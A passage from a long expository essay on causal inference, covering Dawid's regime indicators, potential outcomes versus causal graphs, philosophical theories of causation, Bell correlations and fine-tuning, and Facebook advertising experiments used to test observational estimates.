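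Dawid makes this similarity precise with de Finetti's notion of exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. The Bayesian statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had applied it to such problems in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981). In the drug example, a new patient who will get the drug regardless of their condition is not exchangeable with past takers, because most of those were severe cases. But the new patient may be exchangeable with past takers of the same severity, which is a reason to use the separate recovery rates. *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) describes its conclusion as similar to Lindley and Novick's, and its algorithm as an explicit way to encode the assumptions.

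Dawid's main device is a regime indicator, a variable that shows how the treatment came about. For the drug it has three values: somebody gives the drug, somebody withholds it, or the doctors decide as usual. The simplest assumption would be that recovery is independent of the regime given the treatment. This is false in the drug example, because takers recover at a rate of 0.58 when doctors decide and 0.70 when everyone gets the drug. But two other statements are true:

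- Severity is independent of the regime.
- Recovery is independent of the regime, given severity and treatment.

Together, the two statements justify adjusting for severity. The first allows the analyst to take the shares of mild and severe patients from the doctors' records, and the second allows the same for each group's recovery rate. The result is again 0.70.

If the drug affects severity instead, the first statement is false, but severity is independent of the regime given the treatment. The shares must then come from the patients in the doctors' records who took the drug, and the result is 0.58. Choosing the direction of the arrow between severity and drug therefore means choosing between two statements about conditional independence.

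Records from several regimes can test such statements. In the merged archive from an earlier section, doctors chose the treatment for half of the patients and a coin flip decided for the rest. Once each entry includes its regime, the recovery rates separate:

| Regime | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Coin flip decides | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A randomised trial is a set of observations made while a coin determines the treatment. If the data record the regime, meaning how each patient's treatment was chosen, an intervention becomes one more condition. Counting patients in the archive then gives the probability of recovery given the drug and assignment by coin flip, which is an ordinary conditional probability. The archive would also support the first of Dawid's two statements, because half of the patients in each regime are severe cases.

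But if the archive contains only patients whose doctors chose their treatment, the coin-flip regime never occurs in the data. Positivity fails for the regime, and adding more such patients won't fill in the second row. The analyst can fill it in only by assuming that certain numbers are the same in both regimes.

In Dawid's framework, the decision-maker chooses the regime, so it has no probability distribution, and "independent of the regime" means that a distribution is the same in every regime. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) works out which of the usual rules of independence still hold for such statements. In a later article, Dawid used proofs that treat several regime indicators as independent random variables. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, object that this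 violates the conditions of his framework, but show that his conclusions are still correct. In the archive, the 0.70 would be the same whether a coin flip decided for half of the patients or for a tenth of them.

Dawid also distinguishes between the treatment someone is selected for and the treatment they receive. Suppose evening headaches last longer than morning ones and people mostly take aspirin in the evening. Being selected for aspirin is then a sign of a longer headache, whichever treatment the person receives. An analyst who compares takers with non-takers directly has to assume that selection carries no such information. The analyst cannot test this assumption with passive records, because everyone in them received the treatment they were selected for. Dawid considers random assignment the most convincing reason to accept it.

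He credits Pearl with pioneering explicit intervention variables in 1993 and professes not to know why Pearl largely abandoned them soon afterwards.

### Reducing causal questions to probabilistic ones

In *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021) compare a formal language for probabilities with one that also covers the probabilities of what would happen under interventions. They prove that deciding whether a set of statements is consistent is no harder for a computer in the causal language than in the purely probabilistic one. This result from logic might seem to settle the argument in favour of probability.

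They do this by translating causal statements into probabilistic ones. For example, take the table in which X and Y agree in 80% of cases, and ask whether P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) could be 0.95. The translation proceeds in three steps:

1. List every possible type of case. A type specifies the values of X and Y without interference and after each intervention that the question mentions.
2. Choose a causal order, such as X before Y, and discard every type that conflicts with it.
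3. Treat the remaining types like balls in an urn, and rewrite each statement as a claim about their shares.

As with the urn earlier, at most nine tenths of the cases can have Y = 1 after do(X = 1), so 0.95 is inconsistent with the table.

The number of possible types grows exponentially, but any consistent set of statements can be satisfied using no more types than the length of the statements, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. If the statements only compare or add probabilities, deciding whether they are consistent is NP-complete in both languages. If they include conditional probabilities or products, it is as hard in both languages as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

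Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite this work as showing that causal queries always reduce to purely probabilistic ones. The computation does reduce in this way, but the translation supplies no missing information. If we used the procedure to test whether the answer could be 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, it would return "yes" for each. The shares in the urn include information about how cases would respond to an intervention, and Mossé and colleagues themselves stress that passive observation does not reveal this.

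### Priors that data cannot change

When an effect is not identifiable, the identification algorithm behind do-calculus reports failure, whereas a Bayesian model with a proper prior still gives a probability distribution for the effect. Lattimore and Rohde explain that the data determine the observational distribution and bear on the effect of the intervention only through it. Given the observational distribution, the analyst's beliefs about the effect come entirely from the prior, and more data do not change them.

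Suppose nobody recorded severity in the drug example. The records then show that 290 of 500 takers and 360 of 500 non-takers recovered. They do not include the recovery rate the non-takers would have had with the drug, q₁, or the rate the takers would have had without it, q₀. If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.29 + 0.5 × q₁, and if no one did, it would be 0.36 + 0.5 × q₀.

One analyst considers all values of q₁ and q₀ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and so expects an effect of −0.07 and gives the drug a 37% chance of being beneficial. A second analyst suspects that doctors mostly give the drug to severe cases, puts q₁ near 0.82 and q₀ near 0.48 (the true values), and therefore expects an effect of +0.10. Adding more patients with the same recovery rates, however many, would not bring the two estimates closer.

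A prior can still be useful. Lattimore and Rohde point out that a Bayesian can assume that an independence holds approximately or with high probability, whereas do-calculus requires a definite yes or no. *Causal inference with Bayes rule* adds that the data may still give useful bounds. A default flat prior on the observational distribution does little harm, because a modest amount of data outweighs it, but one on q₁ and q₀ is risky because it determines the answer. The 37% then looks like a finding even though part of it is an assumption. Lattimore and Rohde expect that analysts will often find this prior too difficult to choose responsibly.

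Do-calculus can also help a Bayesian when the effect is identifiable. In the example with smoking, tar and a hidden gene, a direct Bayesian analysis would have to infer the unrecorded gene for every person, along with many parameters that the data cannot determine. Lattimore and Rohde avoid this by rewriting the model in terms of parameters that the data do determine, which gives the front-door formula. They acknowledge that this formula came from do-calculus, and that without it they have no systematic and practical way to find such rewritings.

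### Potential outcomes and graphs

Many statisticians and economists use a different notation, potential outcomes. Each patient has two of them: Y(1), the outcome with the drug, and Y(0), the outcome without it. An assumption called consistency states that the observed outcome is the one that belongs to the treatment the patient took. The other remains unknown, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data. Wang, Richardson and Robins compare this notation with structural equations and graphs in *Causal Inference* and show how to translate between them. Here is what lets passive records settle the effect of the drug in each of four notations:

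| Notation | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | Severity affects both drug and recovery, which have no hidden common cause |
| Potential outcomes | The drug does not affect severity, and among equally severe patients, taking it is unrelated to Y(1) and to Y(0) |
| Two-world model | Both worlds share the distribution of severity and the recovery rate for each severity and treatment |
| Regime indicator | Severity is independent of the regime, and so is recovery given severity and treatment |

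The notations are not fully interchangeable. Suppose a hospital wants to know how withdrawing the drug would affect the patients who now take it. Their recovery rate would fall from 0.58 to 0.48, since 80% of them are severe cases. Do-notation cannot directly express this second rate, because it describes patients who took the drug but had they not taken it. In potential outcomes, it is the probability that Y(0), the outcome without the drug, is recovery among patients who took the drug. Dawid can express it too, as the recovery rate of patients who were selected for the drug but prevented from taking it. He still objects to potential outcomes because they split one outcome into two that nobody can observe together, while a decision requires only a separate distribution for each option.

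Structural equations can involve far more assumptions than they appear to. Wang and colleagues count them for a model with three yes-or-no variables, such as severity, drug and recovery. A patient has one severity, two potential treatments (one for each severity) and four potential recoveries (one for each combination of severity and treatment). These seven yes-or-no quantities have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so it takes 127 numbers to describe their joint distribution. The assumption about potential outcomes in the table removes 4 of the 127. If the noise terms in the three equations are independent, as in most textbook models, only 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 numbers are needed.

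The average effect does not require the other 104 restrictions, and most of them cannot be tested even in a randomised trial. One of them is that the treatment a patient would get as a severe case is unrelated to how the same patient would fare as a mild case. No experiment can observe the same patient in both conditions at once. The extra restrictions allow more conclusions, for example about how much of a drug's effect would remain if a patient's blood pressure stayed at the level it would have had without the drug.

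Some disputes between the two schools are again about words. The economist Guido Imbens argued in 2019 that potential outcomes capture certain assumptions more easily than graphs do, such as that a treatment never harms anyone. Pearl replied that his approach consists of structural causal models, which graphs only summarise, and that he writes this assumption with the same formula as Imbens. Wang and colleagues agree with Imbens if potential outcomes are compared with graphs alone, but with Pearl if structural equations are included.

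Richardson and Robins have also combined the two notations in a single diagram, which splits the treatment into two nodes, one for what the patient would have taken and one for what somebody assigns, and labels everything downstream as a potential outcome. Wang and colleagues use such a diagram to derive an independence from a graph that, according to Pearl's textbook, did not imply it. Changing the notation can therefore help people correct a mistake, even if it adds no assumptions.

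### Disagreements about practice

How much an analyst should assume is a practical question. A causal graph of ten variables with no hidden common causes makes predictions about interventions on any of the 1,023 non-empty sets of its variables. A two-world model or an assumption about potential outcomes usually covers only one intervention, so it can be right even if other parts of the graph are wrong. However, Wang and colleagues observe that people who work with potential outcomes sometimes assume independences without justifying them, and that a graph or a set of equations can make the justification explicit. They recommend defining the effect in potential outcomes, using a graph or equations to state and examine the assumptions, and only then deriving a formula and estimating it.

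The approaches also have different defaults for questions about individuals. Mlodozeniec and colleagues imagine a friend who took aspirin before an exam and wonders whether a larger dose would have ended her headache in time. The standard method for structural causal models keeps every noise term the same in the imagined case. This makes sense if the noise stands for her general health, but not if it stands for random variation in how much of the drug each tablet contains, since a larger dose would have involved different tablets. A structural model can allow for this with separate noise terms for each dose, but the analyst has to think to include them.

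Gelman's doubts about finding graphs from data don't depend on notation. In a comment below his review, he says that in the problems he has worked on, everything is connected to everything else, so there is no sparse structure to discover. If he is right about those problems, they have no missing arrows for discovery algorithms to rely on.

Imbens's main practical complaint is that the literature on graphs contains toy models and few substantive empirical examples, at least in economics. Pearl concedes that there is "much truth" in this, but blames economists for rejecting graphs from the start. He points to epidemiology, where he says graphs have become a second language for scholars and field workers. How widely a field uses graphs is weak evidence for either side, because it does not show whether the researchers who use them get more accurate answers.

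## The argument over whether the nature of causation changes inference

Two analysts can use the same notation and still disagree about what a cause is. Their disagreement matters to someone predicting the result of an action only if it changes what that person can conclude from the data.

### What a cause might be

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we never observe one event producing another. We see that heat regularly follows flame, and habit makes us expect the heat. According to regularity theories, causation is nothing more than such patterns. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1912 that philosophers drop the word "cause", because the equations of physics relate a system's states at different times without identifying one as the cause of another. Pearl accepts this for a model of the whole universe, since nothing is left outside it to intervene. But scientists study parts of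 the universe, and it is possible to intervene on a part from outside it.

Regularities alone do not separate causes from signs, since a falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it. Hans Reichenbach tried to use probabilities to tell them apart. *On modifications of Reichenbach's principle of common cause* (2013) splits his principle into two claims. The first is that if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The second is that if they only have a common cause, the correlation disappears once we know the state of that cause. For example, among days with the same air pressure, the barometer reading does not help predict storms.

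David Papineau once tried to reduce causation to patterns of correlation, but in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) he rejects that idea because of failures of faithfulness. Birth control pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancies, which cause clots too. The two effects could cancel exactly, as in the thermostat example. A researcher can usually ignore such a coincidence, but a definition of causation has to cover it.

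Papineau's new theory looks at the laws behind the correlations. Suppose that weight and anxiety are independent and that both raise blood pressure:

- Blood pressure = Weight + Anxiety + Noise

Algebra allows us to put blood pressure first:

- Weight = Blood pressure − (Anxiety + Noise)
- Anxiety = Blood pressure − (Weight + Noise)

The terms in brackets are now the noise terms, but they overlap, so they are not independent. Only the original order has independent noise terms. According to Papineau, X causes Y exactly when X comes before Y in a system of deterministic laws with independent noise.

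The table in which X and Y agree in 80% of cases is a problem for this theory, because the forward and reverse models both have independent noise. Papineau answers that some unwanted systems of equations are not genuine laws, and that others stop working when we add variables. He cites a theorem that whenever correlations leave a causal direction open, some possible further correlation would settle it. An observer who could measure any variable might therefore learn causal directions that an observer of X and Y alone cannot. But Papineau admits that the necessary variable may not exist, and the inference would still require the faithfulness assumption.

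James Woodward defines causation through interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention must be unrelated to Y's other causes and affect Y only through X. This definition of an intervention uses the word "cause", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the charge that such theories are circular. Woodward explains one causal claim by means of others, without claiming to reduce causation to something else.

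Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to start from human agency instead. In their view, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. According to the encyclopedia, free action is an inadequate basis for such a theory, and one of Papineau's examples shows one reason why. Parents who freely choose an expensive school tend to be wealthy, and wealth also improves exam results in other ways. Their choice is free but is not an intervention, so comparing their children with others overstates the school's effect.

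Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" means that causal conclusions need causal premises. Papineau can answer her in principle, because his premise that the noise terms are independent mentions only probabilities. In practice, the noise terms stand for influences that nobody has measured. To defend their independence, an investigator would have to argue that nothing unmeasured affects two of the variables, which is a causal premise.

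*Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) surveys these and other theories and concludes that none gives a complete reduction of causation. Waiting for the right theory would therefore delay an investigation for a long time.

### Two reasoners with the same models

Suppose a follower of Hume and a follower of Woodward both study the drug records from the first section. They consider the same two models. In one, severity affects the prescription, and in the other, the drug affects severity. Both initially give the first model a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The models fit the records equally well, so the records don't change these probabilities.

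The first model predicts a recovery rate of 0.70 if everyone takes the drug, and the second predicts 0.58. Both reasoners give the models weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so they expect a rate of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.688. If no one takes the drug, they expect 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.612. They agree on a benefit of 7.6 percentage points, although one sees it as a regularity among people who receive the drug by policy and the other as the result of an intervention.

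The general rule, with m running over the admissible models, is:

P(outcome | action, data) = Σ P(outcome | action, m) × P(m | data)

Bayes' rule gives the last factor from the priors and how well each model fits the data. No term in the calculation depends on what causation is, so a follower of Russell who refused to use the word "cause" would get the same number.

This result is nearly true by construction, because sharing a model here includes sharing its predictions for each action. But it shows where metaphysics could make a difference. A theory of causation can change which models someone considers, how probable those models seem, or what they predict for an action. Papineau concedes in an earlier paper that his theory offers nothing new to market researchers who want to know whether advertising increases sales. He hopes it explains how causation can have a direction when the fundamental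 laws do not.

### Whether common causes must remove correlations

The causal Markov condition extends Reichenbach's principle to whole causal graphs, and most methods for finding these graphs rely on it. Cartwright's best-known counterexample is a chemical plant whose process works at random in 80% of runs. The process yields both a chemical and a pollutant when it works, and neither when it fails. Starting the process is the common cause of both products. The condition implies that the products are independent once the process has started, so they should appear together in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs, but they appear together in 80%.

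Daniel Hausman and Woodward defended the condition by connecting it to intervention. They argued that once we fix all the chemical's causes in the model, any remaining variation in the chemical behaves like an intervention on it. If the pollutant still varied with the chemical, the chemical would have to cause the pollutant. Cartwright rejects this connection. Someone could destroy the chemical without changing the amount of pollutant, so the chemical does not cause the pollutant, yet the two remain correlated when nobody interferes.

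Yudkowsky, in *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen*, treats the condition more as a rule for drawing causal graphs. If our remaining uncertainties about two variables are correlated, we should add another arrow or a common cause. For the plant, we could add a variable for whether the process worked. Given that variable, the products are independent of each other. This would usually be reasonable in a real plant, where a valve or a temperature probably determines whether the process works. Cartwright's case requires genuine chance, with no earlier state that determines whether the process will work.

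The two sides can make different predictions. Consider an analyst who accepts the Markov condition and is sure she has recorded every common cause. She has to draw an arrow between the chemical and the pollutant, and if she points it at the pollutant, she will predict that destroying the chemical reduces pollution. A follower of Cartwright also allows a model without the arrow, in which the pollutant still appears in 80% of runs after the chemical is destroyed. But the disagreement shrinks if the analyst allows for a hidden common cause, because a model with one also predicts 80%. For most practical purposes, doubting that the list of common causes is complete has the same effect as doubting the Markov condition.

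Papineau discusses a different counterexample, from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, though neither affects the other and they need not have a common cause. Papineau replies that his version of the principle does not apply, because the laws behind each series relate one year to the next, not sea levels to bread prices in the same year. An analyst who took the principle to cover every correlation would look for a causal link that does not exist. She could normally avoid this mistake by comparing yearly changes instead of levels, whatever she thinks causation is.

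### Independence and time as signs of direction

A flagpole's height and the sun's position determine the length of its shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow's length and the sun's position, but the shadow does not cause the height. In *Flagpoles anyone?*, Woodward examines this old puzzle using assumptions about independence and invariance that machine learning researchers use to infer causal direction.

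Suppose that poles are 10 or 20 metres tall, and that a high sun gives shadows as long as the pole and a low sun gives shadows twice as long:

| | High sun | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| 10-metre pole | 10-metre shadow | 20-metre shadow |
| 20-metre pole | 20-metre shadow | 40-metre shadow |

If all four combinations of height and sun position are equally common, height is independent of the sun's position. Shadow length is not independent of it, because 40-metre shadows occur only under a low sun. This suggests that height and the sun's position are the causes and shadow length is the effect.

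But a photographer might keep only pictures of 20-metre shadows. In that archive, the taller the pole, the higher the sun, so the two look perfectly dependent. Papineau would say that the archive does not come from the right kind of laws, because selecting on an effect destroys the independence of its causes. Someone who thinks that independent causes are merely common would call this an exception. Neither can tell from the pictures alone how the photographer chose them.

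Time order is a simpler guide to the direction of causation. The probabilistic theories of I. J. Good and Patrick Suppes, from the 1960s and 1970s, required a cause to come before its effect. Later theories, including Papineau's, try to derive the direction from probabilities, which in principle allows causes to come after their effects.

When records are dated, it rarely matters to a prediction whether someone rules out backward causation or just considers it very unlikely. Suppose that X in the 80% table happens on Monday and Y on Tuesday, and that they have no hidden common cause. Someone who rules out backward causation predicts that setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X instead, that probability is 0.5. Someone who gives this reverse model a one in a thousand chance of being true therefore predicts 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.7997.

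### Variables that nobody can manipulate

The statistician Paul Holland held that there is "no causation without manipulation". If he is right, asking for the effect of a person's sex, race or weight may be a mistake. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, notes that factors such as gender and race have consequences even though they do not fit a conception of causation based on experiments.

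Weight shows what is at stake. Nobody can simply set it, and different ways of changing it have different side effects. Suppose that 10% of an obese population would die within some period, and that the effects of losing weight simply add up:

| Way of losing weight | Effect of the lower weight | Other effects | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | −3 points | −1 point | 6% |
| Surgery | −3 points | +2 points | 9% |
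| Smoking | −3 points | +5 points | 12% |

A follower of Holland would say that only the answers in the last column are well defined. Pearl would also give weight itself an effect of −3 points, calculated by replacing the equation for weight and leaving everything else unchanged. In a post on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he says that denying obesity has effects because interventions have side effects is like denying that stars move because telescopes are imperfect.

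If both sides accept the whole table, they agree about exercise, surgery and smoking. They may differ about a new medicine that reduces weight and has no other effect. Pearl's model predicts a death rate of 7%, whereas a follower of Holland who does not accept the second column has no prediction until somebody tests the medicine. The 7% depends on the assumption that losing weight has the same effect however it happens, but losing muscle might not help as losing fat does. Trials of several weight-loss methods could reveal such a difference, which would be more informative than deciding whether weight is a proper cause.

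Researchers can sometimes change a related variable when they cannot change the original. They cannot randomise an applicant's sex, but they can randomise the name on the application, which changes what sex the employer believes the applicant to be. This measures hiring discrimination based on that belief, but not any effect the applicant's sex had through schooling or earlier jobs.

### Why Bell correlations are the hardest case

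Some correlations in quantum physics have no ordinary causal explanation. In a Bell experiment, a source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory randomly chooses a setting, 0 or 1, and obtains an outcome, also 0 or 1, before light could bring it the other laboratory's setting. A run counts as a success if the outcomes differ when both settings are 1, or agree for any other combination of settings.

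The obvious explanation is a common cause. Perhaps the particles leave the source with instructions for each setting. Let a₀ and a₁ be the left particle's answers to the two settings, and b₀ and b₁ the right particle's. To succeed every time, they would need:

- a₀ = b₀
- a₀ = b₁
- a₁ = b₀
- a₁ ≠ b₁

The first three lines make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. No set of instructions can satisfy more than three lines, so the success rate cannot exceed 75%. Extra randomness in the laboratories does not help. *Bell's go theorem* (2026) explains that, by a theorem of Arthur Fine, any such model can do no more than a mixture of fixed sets of instructions. Quantum theory predicts a success rate of about 85% for suitable settings, and experiments have confirmed that correlations exceed the limit for common causes.

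*The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (Wood and Spekkens, 2012) examines how methods for finding causal graphs handle this case. Algorithms that use only independences return the graph with a hidden common cause, which cannot produce the 85%. They return the same graph for a different quantum experiment that instructions can explain. The two experiments have identical independences, so only the strength of the correlations distinguishes them.

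Suppose the left setting does affect the right outcome, faster than light. In a simple model, both outcomes copy a shared coin, except that the right outcome is flipped when both settings are 1. Random noise then flips the right outcome in 15% of runs, which gives a success rate of 85%.

If the coin is fair, the right outcome is 1 in half of the runs whatever the left setting is, so people in the right laboratory can't detect the left setting from their outcomes. But suppose the coin lands on 1 in 60% of runs and the right setting is 1. The right outcome is then 1 in 57% of runs when the left setting is 0, and in 43% when the left setting is 1. From a large batch of runs, people in the right laboratory could infer the left setting before a light signal from the left laboratory could reach them. Quantum theory rules out such faster-than-light signals. The model avoids them only because its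 coin is exactly fair, which is what Wood and Spekkens mean by fine-tuning. Like the thermostat, the model violates faithfulness, because the left setting influences the right outcome but exact cancellation leaves the two uncorrelated.

They prove that every classical causal model has this problem if its graph has no cycles. The argument works by elimination:

1. The two settings are independent of each other, and each is independent of the outcome in the other laboratory. Without fine-tuning, none of these pairs can have an arrow or a hidden common cause.
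2. The outcomes are correlated, so something has to connect them. An arrow from the left outcome to the right one would also create a correlation between the left setting and the right outcome, which does not exist. The same reasoning excludes the opposite arrow.
3. Only a hidden common cause of the two outcomes remains. An arrow from an outcome to its own setting would let that common cause link the setting to the distant outcome, so it is excluded too.
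4. The graphs that are left all obey the 75% limit, and the observed correlations do not.

The proof covers some proposals that avoid influences faster than light. Superdeterminism holds that whatever produces the outcomes also influences the supposedly free settings. Retrocausal models let a setting influence the particles at an earlier time. *Comparing the cost of violating causal assumptions in Bell experiments* (2024) describes this as a local channel that goes through the past to the other laboratory. In each case, a setting is connected to the distant outcome, and the model's parameters have to balance for that connection to stay hidden.

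### Replies to the fine-tuning argument

*Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019) describes two ways to revise our ideas of causation. One can accept fine-tuning and explain it, or change what counts as a common cause.

The physicist Antony Valentini takes the first way. He works with pilot-wave theory, in which a wave guides particles that have definite positions, and influences can travel faster than light. Valentini argues that the hidden positions have settled into a statistical equilibrium, somewhat as gas spreads evenly through a room. The influences are undetectable only in that state, so their exact balance has a physical explanation. Wood and Spekkens find this less objectionable than fine-tuning without a reason. But equilibrium is never perfect, and any departure from it could in principle allow signals faster than light. Valentini accepts this and has suggested where to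 look for the largest departures.

Faster-than-light influences also fit badly with relativity, because observers in relative motion can disagree about which measurement came first. *Gisin's Argument and the Limits of Causal Explanations in Relativistic Spacetime* (2026) considers models in which the influence runs forward in each observer's time order. If the experimenters can choose their settings independently, the causal connections in these models cannot be the same for all observers.

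Quantum causal models take the other approach. *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (2016) replaces ordinary probabilities with quantum ones and treats the shared quantum system as a common cause. According to *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* (2021), this keeps the part of Reichenbach's principle that requires a causal link between correlated events, but drops the requirement that knowing a common cause make its effects independent in the classical sense. This avoids fine-tuning but leaves open the measurement problem, the question of how a quantum measurement comes to have one definite outcome. Wood and Spekkens had warned that such a formalism would count as an explanation only if someone showed it was more than a mathematical device.

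Retrocausal models still have defenders. *Reproducing EPR correlations without superluminal signalling* (2025) describes fine-tuned versions as worth studying but concedes that there is no empirical sign of backward effects. *Bell's go theorem* is an attempt to save local causes by changing what realism means. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (2026) was written by people who agree that the theorem is correct and that it does not establish a faster-than-light influence between outcomes, but who could not agree on a detailed explanation.

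All of them can use quantum theory to predict the success rate for any pair of settings, and they will get the same answer, as in the two-reasoner test, though their disagreement here is harder to resolve. Valentini's theory is the exception because it allows states outside equilibrium and therefore predicts signals that standard quantum theory forbids. An experiment could settle that difference, but a Bell experiment that only confirms the 85% can't distinguish a retrocausal model from a quantum common cause.

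The correlations between entangled particles give little reason to distrust a drug study. Papineau points out that they appear only under carefully controlled conditions, because entangled particles normally interact with their surroundings before anyone could measure them in a coordinated way. But the correlations do show that the causal Markov condition, in its classical form, is not a truth of logic, so an investigator who relies on it is assuming something about the part of the world under study.

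### Whether intervention needs a category of its own

In a Boston Review article on Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin observes that all our evidence for causation seems to consist of correlations. Even a randomised trial ends with a correlation between the assigned treatment and the outcome. Maudlin still distinguishes observing from intervening. If red cars have more accidents, he says, the reason may be that adventurous drivers like red, in which case buying a different colour will not make anyone safer.

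Maudlin objects to the line Pearl draws between interventions and counterfactuals. Someone holding a lamp over a stone floor knows that dropping it would break it. If she keeps holding it, she must also accept that it would have broken had she let go. Maudlin concludes that anyone who can reason about interventions can also reason about counterfactuals. In his own theory, he traces both causation and counterfactuals to the laws of nature.

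Pearl answered on his blog, in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), that one can state interventions as counterfactuals but need not. A graph with some arrows erased gives the average effect of an action without any claim about what would have happened to a particular person. He added that some counterfactual questions, such as whether a drug caused Joe's death, go beyond what experiments can answer.

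The two kinds of question look alike in the lamp example because every lamp would break. Patients respond differently to treatment, and in an earlier example even the results of every possible trial could not show whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. Maudlin is right that the two kinds of reasoning belong together, but Pearl's distinction reflects a real difference in what data can establish.

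In *Intervention and Experiment*, Irina Mikhalevich argues that, other things being equal, intervening does not in general give better evidence than observing. She defines intervention as a deliberate disturbance of the system under study, made to learn about it. Her main example is John Snow's work on cholera in nineteenth-century London. Snow found that infections varied with the water supply, and which supply a house received was effectively random, unrelated to factors such as social class. Mikhalevich says the results would have been the same if Snow himself had sent contaminated water to randomly chosen houses.

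Mikhalevich also answers an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Suppose we want to test whether everything with property F also has property G. An experimenter gives an object property F and then checks for G, so finding G must raise the probability of the generalisation. An observer who learns both facts at once may gain less support for it. Mikhalevich replies that an observer can also find an object with F first and only then check for G. The calculation depends on the order in which the researcher learns the facts, not on who brought F about.

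That reply works against Okasha, but a generalisation is not yet a causal claim. In the drug example, a researcher could first find out who took the drug and then check who recovered. She would learn that 58% of takers recovered, but not that 70% would recover if everyone took it.

The better reply to Mikhalevich concerns the words "other things being equal". If the water supply was unrelated to every other cause of cholera, Snow lost nothing by not assigning it himself. But he had to argue that it was unrelated, whereas an experimenter can make it so by assigning the supply with coin flips. Maudlin's review adds that a trial can give evidence of causation without an initial causal hypothesis. Random assignment matters more than who does the assigning, however. Yudkowsky notes that even perfectly random numbers fail if a researcher uses the same list to assign two drugs to the same people,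 because each drug's effect then mixes with the other's.

Mikhalevich considers the advantages of intervention largely practical, since researchers don't have to wait for an event and can repeat it. One of her examples is a study of baboons by Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who had watched a troop for years and believed that the animals kept track of each other's rank. To test this, they played recordings in which a high-ranking baboon seemed to submit to another. They might eventually have observed a similar scene without intervening. But if such a scene never occurs naturally, positivity fails, and researchers have no evidence unless they intervene.

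Observation has some advantages over intervention. Mikhalevich points out that a study of vaccines in ordinary use can include many more people than the original trial, under more realistic conditions. Her disagreement with the defenders of intervention is also partly about what counts as an intervention. By her definition nobody intervened in Snow's London, but Woodward's doesn't require a human agent, so a water company could have intervened by accident if it supplied houses without regard to anything else that affects cholera.

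## Comparisons of observational answers with randomised experiments

Researchers can test a judgment like Snow's, that nothing else distorts a comparison, by estimating the same effect from passive records and from a randomised experiment. A set of these comparisons shows how often the assumptions behind observational estimates fail in a particular field, but not what observation could achieve in principle, because richer records might have removed the errors. Even when the two estimates agree, the assumptions may be false, since two errors can cancel.

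Comparisons with millions of participants are usually the most informative, because most of any remaining disagreement is then bias.

### Advertisements on Facebook

Facebook runs randomised experiments for advertisers to test whether their ads work. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 such experiments from 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million users, to test observational methods. In each experiment, Facebook randomly split the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group, and never showed the ad to the control group. When the ad won the automatic auction for a space on a control user's page, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead, so control users saw what they would have seen without the campaign.

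People in the test group saw the ad only if they visited Facebook during the campaign and the ad won an auction for a space on their page. This created an observational study inside each experiment. The researchers set the control group aside and compared the test users who saw the ad with those who did not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They then adjusted for age, gender, activity on Facebook, census data and a composite score based on many other characteristics.

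An ad's lift is the percentage by which it raises the purchase rate among people who see it. In one retailer's experiment with 25.5 million users, 0.045% of the test group bought something online, compared with 0.033% of the control group. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so to produce this overall difference of 0.012 percentage points, it must have raised their purchase rate by about 0.033 points. Users who saw the ad bought at a rate of 0.079%, so about 0.046% would have bought without it. With unrounded figures, the lift was 73%.

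Users in the test group who did not see the ad bought at a rate of 0.025%. Comparing them with those who did suggests a lift of 216%, three times the experimental result. (Gordon and colleagues give 316%, apparently because they expressed one rate as a percentage of the other.) Matching users by age and gender did not help. With all the available data, five statistical methods estimated lifts between 37% and 100%, and one of them came within about one percentage point of the experimental result.

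Other campaigns went much better or much worse. One of the five methods, stratification, compares users who had similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. Here are its results for purchases in six of the campaigns:

| Campaign | Lift in the experiment | 95% confidence interval | Lift by stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.6% | 5% to 13% | 7.1% |
| 4 (the retailer above) | 73% | 49% to 103% | 99% |
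| 1 | 30% | 16% to 46% | 94% |
| 5 | 450% | 306% to 761% | 306% |
| 15 | 2.4% | 0.4% to 5% | −13% |
| 9 | 2.4% | −0.1% to 5% | 1,724% |

The intervals are wide because purchases are rare, even among millions of people. But sampling error cannot explain the result for campaign 9. Only 6.6% of its test group saw the ad, so Facebook's software could be very selective in showing it to likely buyers. To remove the bias, the researchers would have needed another variable with five to ten times the explanatory power of all their existing variables combined.

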